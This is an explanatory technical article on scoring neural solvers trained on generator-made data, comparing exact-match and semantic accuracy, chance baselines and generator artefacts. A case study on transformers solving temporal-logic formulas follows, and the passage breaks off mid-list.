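# Exact-match and semantic accuracy: telling whether a trained solver learned the task or its data generator

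## Trained solvers, their synthetic data and two ways to score an answer

A learned solver is a neural network trained on many pairs of formal problems and solutions to output a solution directly. The problem may be a logical formula to make true, a function to integrate, or a specification that a small program has to meet. These problems usually have many correct answers, but the training data contain only one for each, so a solver can be scored in two ways. Exact-match accuracy is the share of test problems on which the output is identical to the recorded answer. Semantic accuracy is the share on which the output is correct, whether or not it matches. Researchers compare the two scores to judge whether a network has learned what the problems mean or only how to copy the program that produced its data. *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (Hahn, Kreber and colleagues, 2020) popularised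 the comparison with experiments on temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time.

Most of these problems have handwritten classical solvers, which search through candidates or apply known rules until they reach a solution. A learned solver has no such procedure built in. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, explain that the network's output is not guaranteed to be correct, but after training it produces candidate solutions in polynomial time, which classical solvers for hard problems are not guaranteed to do.

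### How a generator makes training data

Training a network in this way commonly takes hundreds of thousands or millions of solved problems, and nobody has collected that many. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) note in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* that large data sets of programs with matching specifications do not exist, so researchers synthesise them. They do this with a generator, a program that samples problems and attaches one solution to each, called the reference solution. Once written, a generator takes little computation to run. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, made training sets of 20 or 40 million pairs for integrals and differential equations.

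Hahn and colleagues also built a data set of propositional formulas, which are statements made of true-or-false variables joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". Their generator samples a random formula with at most five variables, *a* to *e*. It gives "and", "or" and "not" equal weight, and "if and only if" and "exclusive or" half that weight each. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a classical program that looks for truth values that make the formula true. The data set contains only formulas for which such values exist.

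One of those formulas is "b or not (a and d)". The generator records a partial assignment, which lists only values that suffice to make the formula true and leaves the other variables open. To find one, it negates the formula, which here gives "not b, and a, and d", and uses the SAT solver to find a minimal set of values that contradicts the negation. Setting *a* to false, setting *d* to false, or setting *b* to true would each be enough. The generator records whichever one the SAT solver returns, which for this formula was *a* = false.

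The network that Hahn and colleagues trained gives a different answer, *d* = false, which is also correct. If *d* is false, then "a and d" is false, "not (a and d)" is true, and the whole formula is true whatever *a* and *b* are.

The last step is to divide the pairs into training, validation and test sets. In their random-formula data sets, Hahn and colleagues use 800,000 pairs for training, 100,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Researchers use the validation set to monitor training and decide when to stop it. The network never trains on the validation or test sets, which are called held-out data.

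A generator can also work backwards, from the solution to the problem. Lample and Charton used both directions for integrals. Their forward generator samples a random function and asks computer algebra software to integrate it. This is slow for large functions and fails on some, and the generator discards the failures. Their backward generator samples a random function *f*, differentiates it, and records the derivative *f′* as the problem and *f* as the solution. Differentiation always succeeds and takes very little time. The backward generator tends to produce long problems with short solutions, while the forward generator tends to produce short problems with long solutions.

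Factoring whole numbers is an even simpler case. *CALT* (Kera, Arakawa and Sato, 2025) presents a software library in which the generator for this task picks two to five distinct primes below 100, multiplies them to make the problem, and records the primes in ascending order as the solution, so it never has to factor anything. The generator in *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) does the same with polynomials. It samples an outer polynomial and several inner ones, substitutes the inner ones into the outer one, and expands the result to make the problem. The answer is the set of polynomials it sampled.

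### How the network reads a problem and writes an answer

Most of these networks treat mathematics as translation. *Int2Int*, the manual for a software package of the same name (Charton, 2025), illustrates this with addition. The problem 12 + 23 becomes the sequence +, 1, 2, +, 2, 3, which the network has to translate into +, 3, 5. Each symbol in the sequence is a token. Hahn and colleagues write each connective in a logical formula before the parts it applies to, so no brackets are needed. The formula "b or not (a and d)" becomes the sequence or, b, not, and, a, d, and the recorded answer *a* = false becomes two tokens, a and 0.

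Trained solvers usually use the sequence-to-sequence transformer, a network designed in 2017 for translating between human languages. An encoder reads the whole problem and turns it into lists of numbers, using a mechanism called attention that lets each token draw on information from all the others. A decoder then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token that could come next, based on the encoded problem and what it has written so far.

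Training adjusts the network so that the recorded tokens become more probable. For the formula above, the quantity to make small is

loss = −log *p*(a | formula) − log *p*(0 | formula, a),

plus a similar term for the marker that ends the answer. Nothing in this expression asks whether some other answer would have been right. Probability that the network places on "d" as the first token counts against it just as much as probability on a nonsensical token. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, call this problem program aliasing when it arises for programs: many programs meet the same specification, and training towards a single reference program penalises the rest.

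After training, a decoding method turns the model's probabilities into an answer. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several unfinished answers at once. With a beam of width *k*, it extends each answer by every possible next token, scores each result by multiplying its token probabilities, keeps the *k* most probable results and repeats until the answers end.

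An invented example shows how greedy decoding and beam search can give different answers. Suppose a network gives "d" a probability of 0.45 as the first token and "a" a probability of 0.40, and that 0 follows "d" with probability 0.6 and "a" with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "d" and produces *d* = false, whose total probability is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. Beam search with a width of two keeps both first tokens and produces *a* = false, which has a higher probability of 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36. Both answers are correct, but only one matches the reference solution, so changing the decoding method can change a network's exact-match score even when its weights stay the same.

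### Scoring an output

On the formula "b or not (a and d)", with *a* = false as the reference solution, some possible outputs score as follows.

| Output | Identical to the reference? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = false | yes | yes |
| *d* = false | no | yes |
| *a* = false, *d* = false | no | yes |
| *a* = true | no | no |

The last output fails because it leaves *b* and *d* open, and the formula is false when *b* is false and *d* is true. If this formula were the whole test set and the network answered *d* = false, exact-match accuracy would be 0% and semantic accuracy 100%. (The next section goes on to count all the correct answers to this formula.)

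Semantic accuracy here always means the total, including exact matches. Hahn and colleagues, who call exact-match accuracy "syntactic" accuracy, define semantic accuracy in their text as the share of problems on which the network "produced a different solution", but the figures they report under that name are totals. *Deep Learning for Temporal Logics*, a short overview of the same line of work by Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues, repeats the narrower definition.

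Exact-match accuracy needs only a comparison of two strings, while semantic accuracy needs a checker, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct without relying on that comparison. Charton's software uses both. It first compares each output with the reference solution and counts the exact matches. If the two differ, it tests whether the output is a well-formed mathematical object and, if so, runs a checker written for that problem. The two scores are equal when a problem has only one correct answer and one way to write it, as in adding whole numbers.

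All this is practical because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ complete assignments, which is 32 for five variables and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. SAT solvers are far faster than trying every assignment, but no known method is fast on every formula. Checking a complete assignment only requires substituting the values and evaluating the formula. Integrals are also easier to check than to find. Lample and Charton mention that a full description of the standard integration algorithm takes more than 100 pages, whereas checking a proposed integral only requires differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function.

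That claim has exceptions. A partial assignment has to work for every value of the variables it leaves out, so checking *d* = false by brute force means trying all four combinations of *a* and *b*, and the number of combinations doubles with each further open variable. With five variables this is easy. A claim that no solution exists is harder to check, since there are no values to substitute into the formula. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a test procedure for classical solvers that covers both kinds of answer. When a solver reports a satisfying assignment, a small separate program checks the values in the formula. When the solver reports that none exists, it must also supply a formal proof, which another program verifies.

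A checker that takes little compute can also become part of the solver. Bunel and colleagues run the programs in the beam on the examples in the specification, discard those that fail, and return the most probable one left. Lample and Charton count an equation as solved if any answer in a beam of up to 50 is correct. Semantic accuracy under either rule measures the network and the checker together, so it is not comparable with the score of a network that gets one attempt.

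### What the network may have learned

A network that fits its training data may have memorized individual training formulas and their answers. It may have learned patterns specific to the generator, such as which answers the SAT solver tends to report. Or it may have learned the meaning of the task, which for propositional formulas is how "and", "or" and "not" determine whether a statement is true. One network can combine these in different proportions.

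Testing on held-out data detects memorisation of individual items reasonably well, because a network that had only memorised pairs of problems and answers would have no stored answer for a new formula. This works only if no problem appears on both sides of the split, so Charton suggests removing duplicates before setting aside the validation and test sets.

The generator introduces two kinds of pattern of its own. A solution artefact is a pattern in which of several correct solutions the generator records. Langedijk and colleagues point out one in the propositional data of Hahn and colleagues, where the recorded answers always list their variables in alphabetical order. For the formula "not a, and (b or c)" the reference solution is *a* = false, *b* = true. The same values in reverse order would be just as correct, so the alphabetical order comes from the generator and not from the logic.

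A problem artefact is a pattern in the set of problems a generator produces that is not part of the task itself. Shin and colleagues found one in a popular data set for Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Every program behind the tasks contained at least two actions, and at least one was "move". Karel also permits programs with a single action, and programs in which the robot only turns and handles markers, but the data set contained no tasks built from such programs.

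Testing on held-out data from the same generator exposes neither kind of habit. The reference solutions in the test set are also in alphabetical order, so a network benefits from keeping to that order. The Karel restriction also held in both the training and test sets, so a network that had come to assume a "move" in every program would not be penalized for it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Two rules can both fit the training data and have comparable guarantees for fresh data from the same source, yet disagree on data from other sources, which the guarantees do not cover.

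Scoring for correctness as well as for identity helps with solution artefacts, because it gives credit to correct answers that break with the generator's habit. It does not help with problem artefacts, since both scores use the same test problems. Even a careful designer cannot simply build a generator that has no habits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied puzzles made of facts and if-then rules, where the task is to decide whether a given statement follows. If they had drawn uniformly from all the puzzles they allowed, over 99.99% of the draws would have had the maximum size of 30 statements and 120 rules. They had to sample some other way, so they wrote two generators. One samples facts and rules, then works out which statements follow. The other chooses which statements are true, then samples facts and rules that agree. Both can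 produce every puzzle in the space, but with different frequencies, and the laws of logic are the same for both. A network that had learned those laws should therefore cope with puzzles from either generator, including the one it never trained on.

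## What the gap between the two scores can show

Write *E* for exact-match accuracy and *S* for semantic accuracy on the same test problems. If the generator recorded only correct answers, every exact match is also correct, so *S* is never below *E*. Two more numbers follow from these:

gap = *S* − *E*

*A* = (*S* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

The gap is the share of all test problems on which the solver gives a correct answer that differs from the recorded one, and which a string comparison would therefore mark wrong. *A* has the same numerator, but its denominator counts only the problems on which the output differs from the reference, so it measures the solver's accuracy when it departs from the generator.

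The gap and *A* can rank two solvers in opposite orders. Suppose one solver has *E* = 90% and *S* = 99%, and another has *E* = 50% and *S* = 75%. The second has the larger gap, 25 points against 9, but only 50% of its non-matching answers are correct, against 90% for the first. The gap cannot exceed 1 − *E*, so the first solver's gap could be at most 10 points.

Hahn and colleagues took a large gap between the two scores on unfamiliar formulas as a sign that their networks had learned the meaning of the logic rather than the generator's process. A formula with few enough solutions to count by hand shows how far a gap can support that conclusion.

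### Four imaginary solvers

If an answer to the earlier formula, "b or not (a and d)", may fix only one of its three variables, there are six possible answers, since *a*, *b* and *d* can each be true or false. Three are correct: *a* = false, *b* = true and *d* = false. The reference solution is *a* = false. Four hypothetical solvers are each tested on many formulas with these same counts.

| Solver | *E* | *S* | Gap | *A* |
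|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 1/6 | 1/2 | 33 points | 2/5 |
| Correct solver that picks evenly among correct answers | 1/3 | 1 | 67 points | 1 |
| Lookup table holding the generator's answer to every formula | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Correct solver that shares the generator's preference | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The guesser picks the reference one time in six and a correct answer three times in six. Of the five answers that differ from the reference, two are correct, which gives *A* = 2/5. The guesser uses no logic and still has a gap of 33 points, so a gap can arise without any understanding.

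The absence of a gap does not prove copying either. The lookup table and the solver that shares the generator's preference give the same output on every problem, so no score computed from those outputs can distinguish them. *A* is undefined for both, because neither solver departs from the reference and the formula becomes 0/0.

The guesser looks even better if more kinds of answer are allowed. If an answer may fix any number of the three variables, each variable is true, false or open, which makes 27 combinations, or 26 without the empty one. An answer is correct if it contains at least one of *a* = false, *b* = true and *d* = false. Avoiding all three leaves two options for each variable, so eight of the 27 combinations fail, including the empty one, and 19 are correct. A guesser that picks evenly among the 26 matches the reference 4% of the time and is correct 73% of the time. Its gap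 is 69 points, slightly larger than the perfect solver's in the table.

*A* has an advantage over the other scores because it doesn't rise when a solver stores more of the reference answers. In the earlier example with six one-variable answers, a solver that has the reference stored for 90% of the problems and guesses on the rest gets an *E* of 92% and an *S* of 95%, which looks like mastery. But its *A* is still 2/5, the same as if it had guessed on every problem, because all its non-matching answers come from guessing.

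### Why training on one answer can produce others

The training loss penalises all answers except the recorded one, including correct ones. Bunel and colleagues describe this problem as program aliasing. The same loss can still lead a network to give other correct answers, because the one the generator recorded is often hard to predict.

Suppose that, among formulas that look alike to the network, the generator records *a* = false in 50% of cases, *d* = false in 30% and *b* = true in 20%, for reasons buried in the SAT solver's internal workings. If the network gives these answers the probabilities *q*ₐ, *q*_d and *q*_b, its average loss is

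−0.5 log *q*ₐ − 0.3 log *q*_d − 0.2 log *q*_b.

This loss is smallest, at about 1.03 with natural logarithms, when the three probabilities equal the three frequencies. A network that put 98% on *a* = false and 1% on each of the others would have a loss of about 2.31, because the loss is large each time the generator records one of the other two answers. The generator never records *b* = false, so any probability placed there raises the loss. The loss therefore trains the network to spread its probability over the correct answers, although it doesn't test whether an answer is correct.

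If this network always gives its most probable answer, it outputs *a* = false every time, which is always correct but matches the reference only half the time. If it instead samples from its probabilities, it is still always correct, but the match rate falls to 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%. On a real formula the network's estimates will be slightly off, and an answer such as *d* = false may get the highest probability. That would be enough to explain the network's answer to "b or not (a and d)".

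Classical solvers make choices that are hard to predict. Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Learning Hard Optimization Problems*, generated scheduling problems that differed only in how long tasks took on one machine, and ran an optimisation solver on each separately. The recorded schedules changed erratically as those times rose, although other optimal schedules for the same problems formed a much smoother series. Random choices inside the solver and time limits on its search make the jumps worse. But if the solver chooses by a simple rule, such as alphabetical order, a network can learn the rule and its *E* rises.

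Spread-out probabilities alone are weak evidence of understanding. *Jam or Cream First?* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2022) points out that a translation model has to divide its probability between two valid translations, perhaps 0.5 and 0.5. The model would give the same probabilities if it treated only one of the two as valid but could not tell which. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that translation models tend to spread too much probability over the possible outputs. In formal tasks, a checker can resolve the ambiguity by testing whether the alternative answers are valid.

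#### What recorded answers leave out

The likelihood argument works when the network can learn the generator's frequencies. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that likelihood training does well if the source of the answers follows one of a limited set of known policies, because the network can then copy that policy's distribution of answers. Without that assumption, training can fail. In their simplest example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis only 0 is ever correct, and under the other both always are. If the first is true, every recorded answer is 0, which fits both hypotheses. A predictor that answers 0 to every training question and 1 to every other question then has the highest possible likelihood but gets every new question wrong. Real networks rarely generalise this way, but the loss does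 not rule it out.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from recorded answers with learning from a checker's verdicts. In one of its examples, all but one of the hypotheses make 1 correct on every input, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the input. The remaining hypothesis makes only 2 and 3 correct on every input. Asking a checker once whether 1 is correct settles which case holds, so the learner can then answer 1 on every input if the verdict is yes, or 2 if it is no. But if the generator never records 1, no number of recorded answers can show whether 1 is correct.

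Even where recorded answers are enough to learn from, a solver may need many of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that with up to three correct answers per problem, halving the error can take about eight times as many recorded answers in the worst case. If each example lists all the correct answers, about twice as many examples are enough.

These are worst cases and do not predict how a transformer will behave on random formulas, but they show that a recorded pair contains no evidence about the unrecorded answers to the same problem. A network that reliably finds unrecorded answers to new problems must be using regularities across many problems. These may be the rules of logic, or cruder patterns that happen to work on this generator's formulas.

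#### When two correct answers make a wrong one

An answer usually has several tokens, and tokens from two correct answers can combine into a wrong one. For the formula above, the answer *a* = false is the token sequence (a, 0), and *b* = true is (b, 1). Suppose a network gives each answer a probability of one half but picks the two tokens independently. Half the time it will produce (a, 1) or (b, 0), which are both wrong.

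More training does not fix this in a network that chooses all its tokens independently. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) considers a problem whose correct answers are (0, 1) and (1, 0). When both answers serve as training targets, the usual loss is lowest when the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each position, which recovers neither answer. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example from translating "Thank you" into German. A model that allows both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank", but picks each word separately, must also allow "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön".

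Diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once, still have this problem. In an example from *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the prompt allows either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", and the most likely output is "Harry Wars". The error can remain even when the probabilities at each position are exactly right, because the model multiplies them as if the positions were independent.

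The transformers that Hahn and colleagues trained largely avoid this problem because they write one token at a time. After writing b, the network can give nearly all its probability to 1. But it still has to keep track of what it has written, and it has more chances to make a mistake in a longer answer. A network that gives high probability to two correct answers can therefore still produce a wrong one, so a low *A* does not prove that the network has learned nothing about the task.

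Nandwani and colleagues note that most of the leading neural solvers for combinatorial problems in 2020 produced the whole answer at once. They tested one of these, a Sudoku network, which solved 96% of puzzles with a single solution but fewer than 25% of those with several. One likely cause is that the network mixed parts of different solutions. However, it had trained only on single-solution puzzles, so puzzles with several solutions were also unfamiliar, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

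### Chance level

An *S* of 60% may be impressive or worthless, depending on how many answers are correct by luck. If a problem has *N* possible answers, of which *k* are correct and one is the reference, a random guesser has

*E* = 1/*N*, *S* = *k*/*N* and *A* = (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1).

*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating AI benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting random performance only to benchmarks that state it for every task. It does so because readers need to know how much of a score comes from ability and how much from chance or the choice of metric.

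A solver with no understanding may have a better strategy than uniform guessing, so uniform guessing is not always the right comparison. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks in τ-bench, which tests whether AI agents can serve customers according to a company's rules. The agent passes some tasks because the right response is to refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged, and the benchmark mainly checks the database. For logical formulas, the equivalent test is to give the same answer to every problem and see how often it is correct.

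When problems differ in their number of correct answers, the chance level of *A* depends on which problems the solver fails to match. Suppose every problem in a test set has six possible answers, with one correct answer in half the problems and five in the other half. A random guesser has *A* = 2/5 over the whole set. Now take a solver that reproduces the reference on every problem in the first half and guesses on the second. In the second half, four of the five answers that differ from the reference are correct, so the solver's *A* is 4/5. This is twice the chance level for the whole set, even though every non-matching answer was a guess. The fair comparison is with guessing on only the problems where the solver failed to match the reference.

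### How often a correct solver would match anyway

A correct solver with no preference among *k* correct answers matches the reference about 1/*k* of the time. If *E* is far above that rate on held-out problems, the network has probably learned part of the generator's preference. A rough estimate of how much comes from supposing that the solver follows the generator on a share *w* of the problems and chooses evenly among the correct answers on the rest. Then *E* = *w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*, which gives

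*w* = (*kE* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

With three correct answers and *E* = 60%, *w* is 40%. The formula assumes that every answer the solver gives is correct, so it suits only solvers whose *S* is close to 100%.

When *k* varies, the expected match rate is the average of 1/*k* over the problems. In the invented test set above, half the problems have one correct answer and half have five, so a solver that picks uniformly at random among the correct answers matches (1 + 1/5)/2 = 60% of the time. The average number of correct answers is three, but comparing the solver's 60% with 1/3 would wrongly suggest that it had learned which answers the generator tends to produce.

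The count also depends on which answers are allowed. For "b or not (a and d)", the indifferent rate is 1/3 with one-variable answers and 1/19 with all partial assignments to the three variables. Longer problems often have more answers too. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) found that human references for the same sentence differ more in translation than in grammar correction, and that in both tasks the differences grow with sentence length. If the number of correct answers to a formula also grows with its length, *E* will fall on longer formulas even for a perfect solver.

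But few correct solvers are fully indifferent. A program may try variables in alphabetical order, or try false before true, and two programs written independently may share such conventions. A more realistic baseline is how often a second classical solver's answers match the references on the same test problems. Suppose the indifferent rate is 33% and the second solver matches 45% of the time. A network with *E* = 47% then shows little sign of having learned this particular generator's conventions, but one with *E* = 80% very probably has learned some of them. The second solver should not share code with the generator, because the shared code could make their answers agree.

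A low *E* is harder to interpret. A correct solver that consistently chooses certain solutions, say those with *d* = false, could have an *E* near zero. If the generator chooses partly at random, even a network that has learned the generator's frequencies perfectly cannot match its choice every time. With the 50%, 30% and 20% frequencies above, the best possible match rate is 50%.

### Habits that neither score can detect

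All these comparisons concern solution artefacts. A solver that exploits a problem artefact can have a large gap and a high *A*.

Suppose a generator's sampling happens to produce only formulas that *b* = true satisfies, but the generator records *b* = true as the solution for only 20% of them. A solver that always answers *b* = true without reading the formula would have *E* = 20%, *S* = 100%, a gap of 80 points and a perfect *A*. It would look like a solver that had learned logic and ignored the generator. Including this fixed answer when measuring the chance level would expose it, but a subtler shortcut could escape that check and might be detectable only on problems from a different generator.

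### How certain *A* is

*A* is measured only on the problems where the output differs from the reference, so its uncertainty grows as *E* rises. With *n* test problems, there are *m* = *n*(1 − *E*) non-matching answers, and the standard error of *A* is roughly √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*m*). For 1,000 test problems and *A* = 80%, the standard error is 1.4 points when *E* is 20% (800 non-matching answers) and 8.9 points when *E* is 98% (20 non-matching answers).

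The usual interval, *A* plus or minus about two standard errors, is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 20 non-matching answers are correct, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if *A* were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns of this problem in small test sets and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula that keeps a sensible width at the extremes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on synthetic and real evaluation data and also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores.

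For 20 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 16 out of 20, it runs from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to separate a fairly reliable solver from a mediocre one. Larger test sets narrow the interval. With 100,000 test formulas, as in the random-formula data of Hahn and colleagues, an *E* of 98% would leave 2,000 non-matching answers, enough to estimate an *A* of 80% to within about two points.

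## Case: sequences that satisfy temporal logic formulas

Engineers use linear-time temporal logic (LTL) to state how hardware or software should behave over time, for example that every request must eventually receive a grant. In *Transformers Generalize to the Semantics of Logics* (2020), Hahn, Kreber and colleagues trained transformers to read an LTL formula and write a sequence of states that satisfies it. The published version, *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (2021), added a larger data set with formulas closer to those that engineers write, so Hahn and colleagues could also test a network on formulas from a generator it had not trained on.

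### The logic and the task

An LTL formula describes an endless sequence of time steps. At each step every proposition, such as *a* or *b*, is either true or false. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has operators that refer to later steps.

| Operator | Holds at a step if |
|---|---|
| next *p* | *p* holds at the following step |
| *p* until *q* | *q* holds at this step or a later one, and *p* holds at every step before that |
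| eventually *p* | *p* holds at this step or a later one |
| always *p* | *p* holds at this step and at every later one |

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the sequence's first step. "Next" and "until" are enough to define the other two operators. "Eventually *p*" is short for "true until *p*", and "always *p*" is short for "not eventually not *p*". The rule about requests and grants becomes "always (if request, then eventually grant)".

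An answer has to describe an infinite sequence in a short string, so Hahn and colleagues write a few steps followed by a loop that repeats forever. Each step has a condition instead of a full list of truth values. For "next always *a*", a correct answer is one step with the condition "true", which allows anything, and then a loop with the condition *a*. As with partial assignments, an answer is correct only if every sequence that meets its conditions satisfies the formula.

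Deciding whether an LTL formula has any satisfying sequence is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But checking whether one fully specified sequence satisfies the formula takes only polynomial time.

### Where the recorded answers come from

For the larger data set, the generator builds formulas from 55 specification patterns, which are templates for requirements that engineers often write. It joins several patterns with "and", up to a formula size of 126 (operators plus propositions). A software tool called spot then turns the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence step by step and accepts it if the machine returns to certain states infinitely often. The automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula, so the generator searches it for one accepted sequence and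 records that as the reference solution. Hahn and colleagues made about 1.66 million formula-solution pairs this way.

The random-formula data set has one million formulas with at most five propositions and a size of at most 35. The operators "not", "and", "next" and "until" have equal weight. As in the other data set, the recorded answer is whichever correct one Spot returned, although the two sets contain different kinds of formula.

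### Two correct answers to one formula

For the formula "(*b* until *a*) and (*a* until not *a*)", the recorded answer and the network's answer are as follows.

| Step | Reference solution | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* false, *b* true | *a* true |
| 2 | *a* true | *a* false |
| 3 onwards | anything | anything |

In the reference solution, *a* is false at step 1, which satisfies "*a* until not *a*". Since *b* is true at step 1 and *a* is true at step 2, the solution also satisfies "*b* until *a*". In the network's answer, *a* is true at step 1, which satisfies "*b* until *a*" whatever *b* is, and false at step 2, which satisfies "*a* until not *a*". No sequence fits both answers, because they give *a* different values at step 1. The network's answer is also more general because it doesn't constrain *b*.

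Some mismatches are the same solution written differently. For example, "*a* forever" and "*a* once, then *a* forever" describe the same sequences, but a string comparison treats them as different answers. If many of a network's mismatches are of this kind, the gap between exact-match and semantic accuracy overstates how often it finds a different solution.

### Scores on familiar and on longer formulas

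On new formulas from the generator they had trained on, the networks were almost always right.

| Trained on | Tested on | *E* | *S* | Gap | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Patterns | 69.1% | 96.8% | 27.7 points | 90% |
| Random formulas up to size 35 | The same | 83.8% | 98.5% | 14.7 points | 91% |
| The same, tree positions | Random formulas, size 36 to 50 | 67.6% | 92.2% | 24.6 points | 76% |
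| The same, standard positions | Random formulas, size 36 to 50 | 23.6% | 40.5% | 16.9 points | 22% |

In the top two rows, when a network's answer differed from the recorded one, it was still correct about nine times in ten. This is good evidence that the network was doing more than reproducing strings.

The 2020 version contains the stronger claim that the networks learned the semantics of the logic instead of the particularities of the generator. The scores of the 14 networks that Hahn and colleagues compared on random formulas do not fit this claim well. The weakest had an *E* of 78.0% and an *S* of 97.1%, and the strongest had 83.8% and 98.5%. The scores rose together, so the network best at finding correct answers was also best at predicting spot's choice. The gap between *E* and *S* was 19.1 points for the weakest network and 14.7 for the strongest, which would make the weakest look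 like the best evidence for learned semantics. *A* was 87% for the weakest and 91% for the strongest.

The bottom two rows of the table differ only in how the network receives the formula. A transformer needs a label on each token to show its position. Standard labels count from left to right, so a longer formula contains labels that the network never trained on. Tree labels record the path from the top of the formula to the token as a series of left and right turns. Both kinds work equally well up to size 35, but on longer formulas *S* is 92.2% with tree labels and 40.5% with standard ones. A network can therefore fail on unfamiliar formulas because of its input format, even if it has learned a good deal about the operators. The gap barely changes when this happens. With standard labels, it was 14.7 points when *S* was 98.5% and 16.9 points when *S* was 40.5%.

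#### Formulas that spot could not solve

Hahn and colleagues also collected 5,704 pattern formulas that spot failed to solve within its time limit, which Schmitt and colleagues give as 60 seconds. The pattern-trained network answered 83% of them correctly. In the 2020 version, a network trained on random formulas solved 199 of 201 formulas on which the generator had exceeded a 120-second limit.

No reference solution exists for these formulas, so *E* and *A* are undefined, and the networks cannot have scored well by reproducing a recorded answer. But a formula that is hard for spot may still have a simple solution. Spot has to build an automaton for all satisfying sequences before it can search for one, and that automaton can become very large even when a short answer exists. In the example Hahn and colleagues print, the network's answer has nine steps, five of which have the condition "true".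 The pattern formulas also come from the same 55 templates as the training data, so a network could solve them using regularities it learned from those templates.

### Formulas from the other generator

A network that has learned what "next" and "until" mean should be able to apply them to formulas from a different generator. Hahn and colleagues tested this by training on formulas from one generator and testing on formulas from another, then swapping the two.

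| Trained on | Tested on | *E* | *S* | Gap | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Patterns | 69.1% | 96.8% | 27.7 points | 90% |
| Patterns | Random formulas | 0.5% | 38.5% | 38.0 points | 38% |
| Random formulas | Patterns | 1.0% | 24.7% | 23.7 points | 24% |

They read these results as further evidence of learned semantics because the gap grows. For the pattern-trained network, it grew from 27.7 to 38.0 points because *E* fell almost to zero, which raised the largest possible gap from 30.9 to 99.5 points. But the network's share of correct answers fell from 96.8% to 38.5%, and its accuracy on answers that differed from the reference fell from about 90% to 38%.

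Spot produced the recorded answers in both data sets, so a network that had learned its procedure would have kept matching them. Instead, exact matches almost disappeared. The networks had apparently learned which answers spot tends to give for one family of formulas. Their knowledge of the logic also seems to have been largely limited to that family, because they correctly solved fewer than four in ten formulas from the other.

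Hahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that the two distributions are very different. A pattern formula is a list of fairly short requirements, while a random formula can nest one "until" inside another several levels deep. A network might handle each operator correctly in shallow formulas but make mistakes in deep ones. That would explain why *S* fell, but the larger gap does not show understanding, because a network that relied on regularities in its training formulas and was sometimes right by chance would also combine a very low *E* with a moderate *S*. Separating the two explanations would require a chance level, such as the share of random formulas that a single fixed sequence satisfies.

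The same thing happened with metric interval temporal logic, a related logic that attaches time windows to the operators, as in "*p* holds at some point between three and five time units from now". In Omar's *Predicting Timed Traces With Neural Networks* (2022), a network trained on timed patterns had an *E* of 73.8% and an *S* of 93.7% on new pattern formulas. On random formulas of up to the same size, *E* was 2.2% and *S* was 58.5%. The gap between *E* and *S* almost tripled, from 19.9 to 56.2 points, while *A* fell from 76% to 58%. Omar attributes the drop in exact matches to the denser nesting of the random formulas.

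#### Formulas written by people

Hahn and colleagues also tried small benchmark sets from the verification literature, of 11 to 55 formulas each. Schmitt and colleagues give the pooled results. A network trained on random formulas had an *E* of 62.2% and an *S* of 84.4%, which makes *A* 59%. The pattern-trained network had an *E* of 11.3% and an *S* of 50.0%, which makes *A* 44%. So the network trained on random formulas did better on formulas that people had written, even though the other network's training patterns came from engineering practice. Perhaps random formulas cover more ways of combining the operators.

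The individual sets are too small to support much more than that. In a set of 11 formulas, each formula accounts for about nine percentage points of accuracy, and a score of 9 out of 11 has a 95% Wilson interval from 52% to 95%.

One handmade series of formulas is useful because its difficulty grows in a regular way. It starts with "(*a* until *b*) and (*a* until not *b*)". The two target conditions cannot hold at the same step, so the sequence has to reach one first and keep *a* true until it reaches the other. The network managed this. In the 2020 version it failed when the formula had three such conditions:

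- *a* until (*b* and *c*)
- *a* until (not *b* and *c*)
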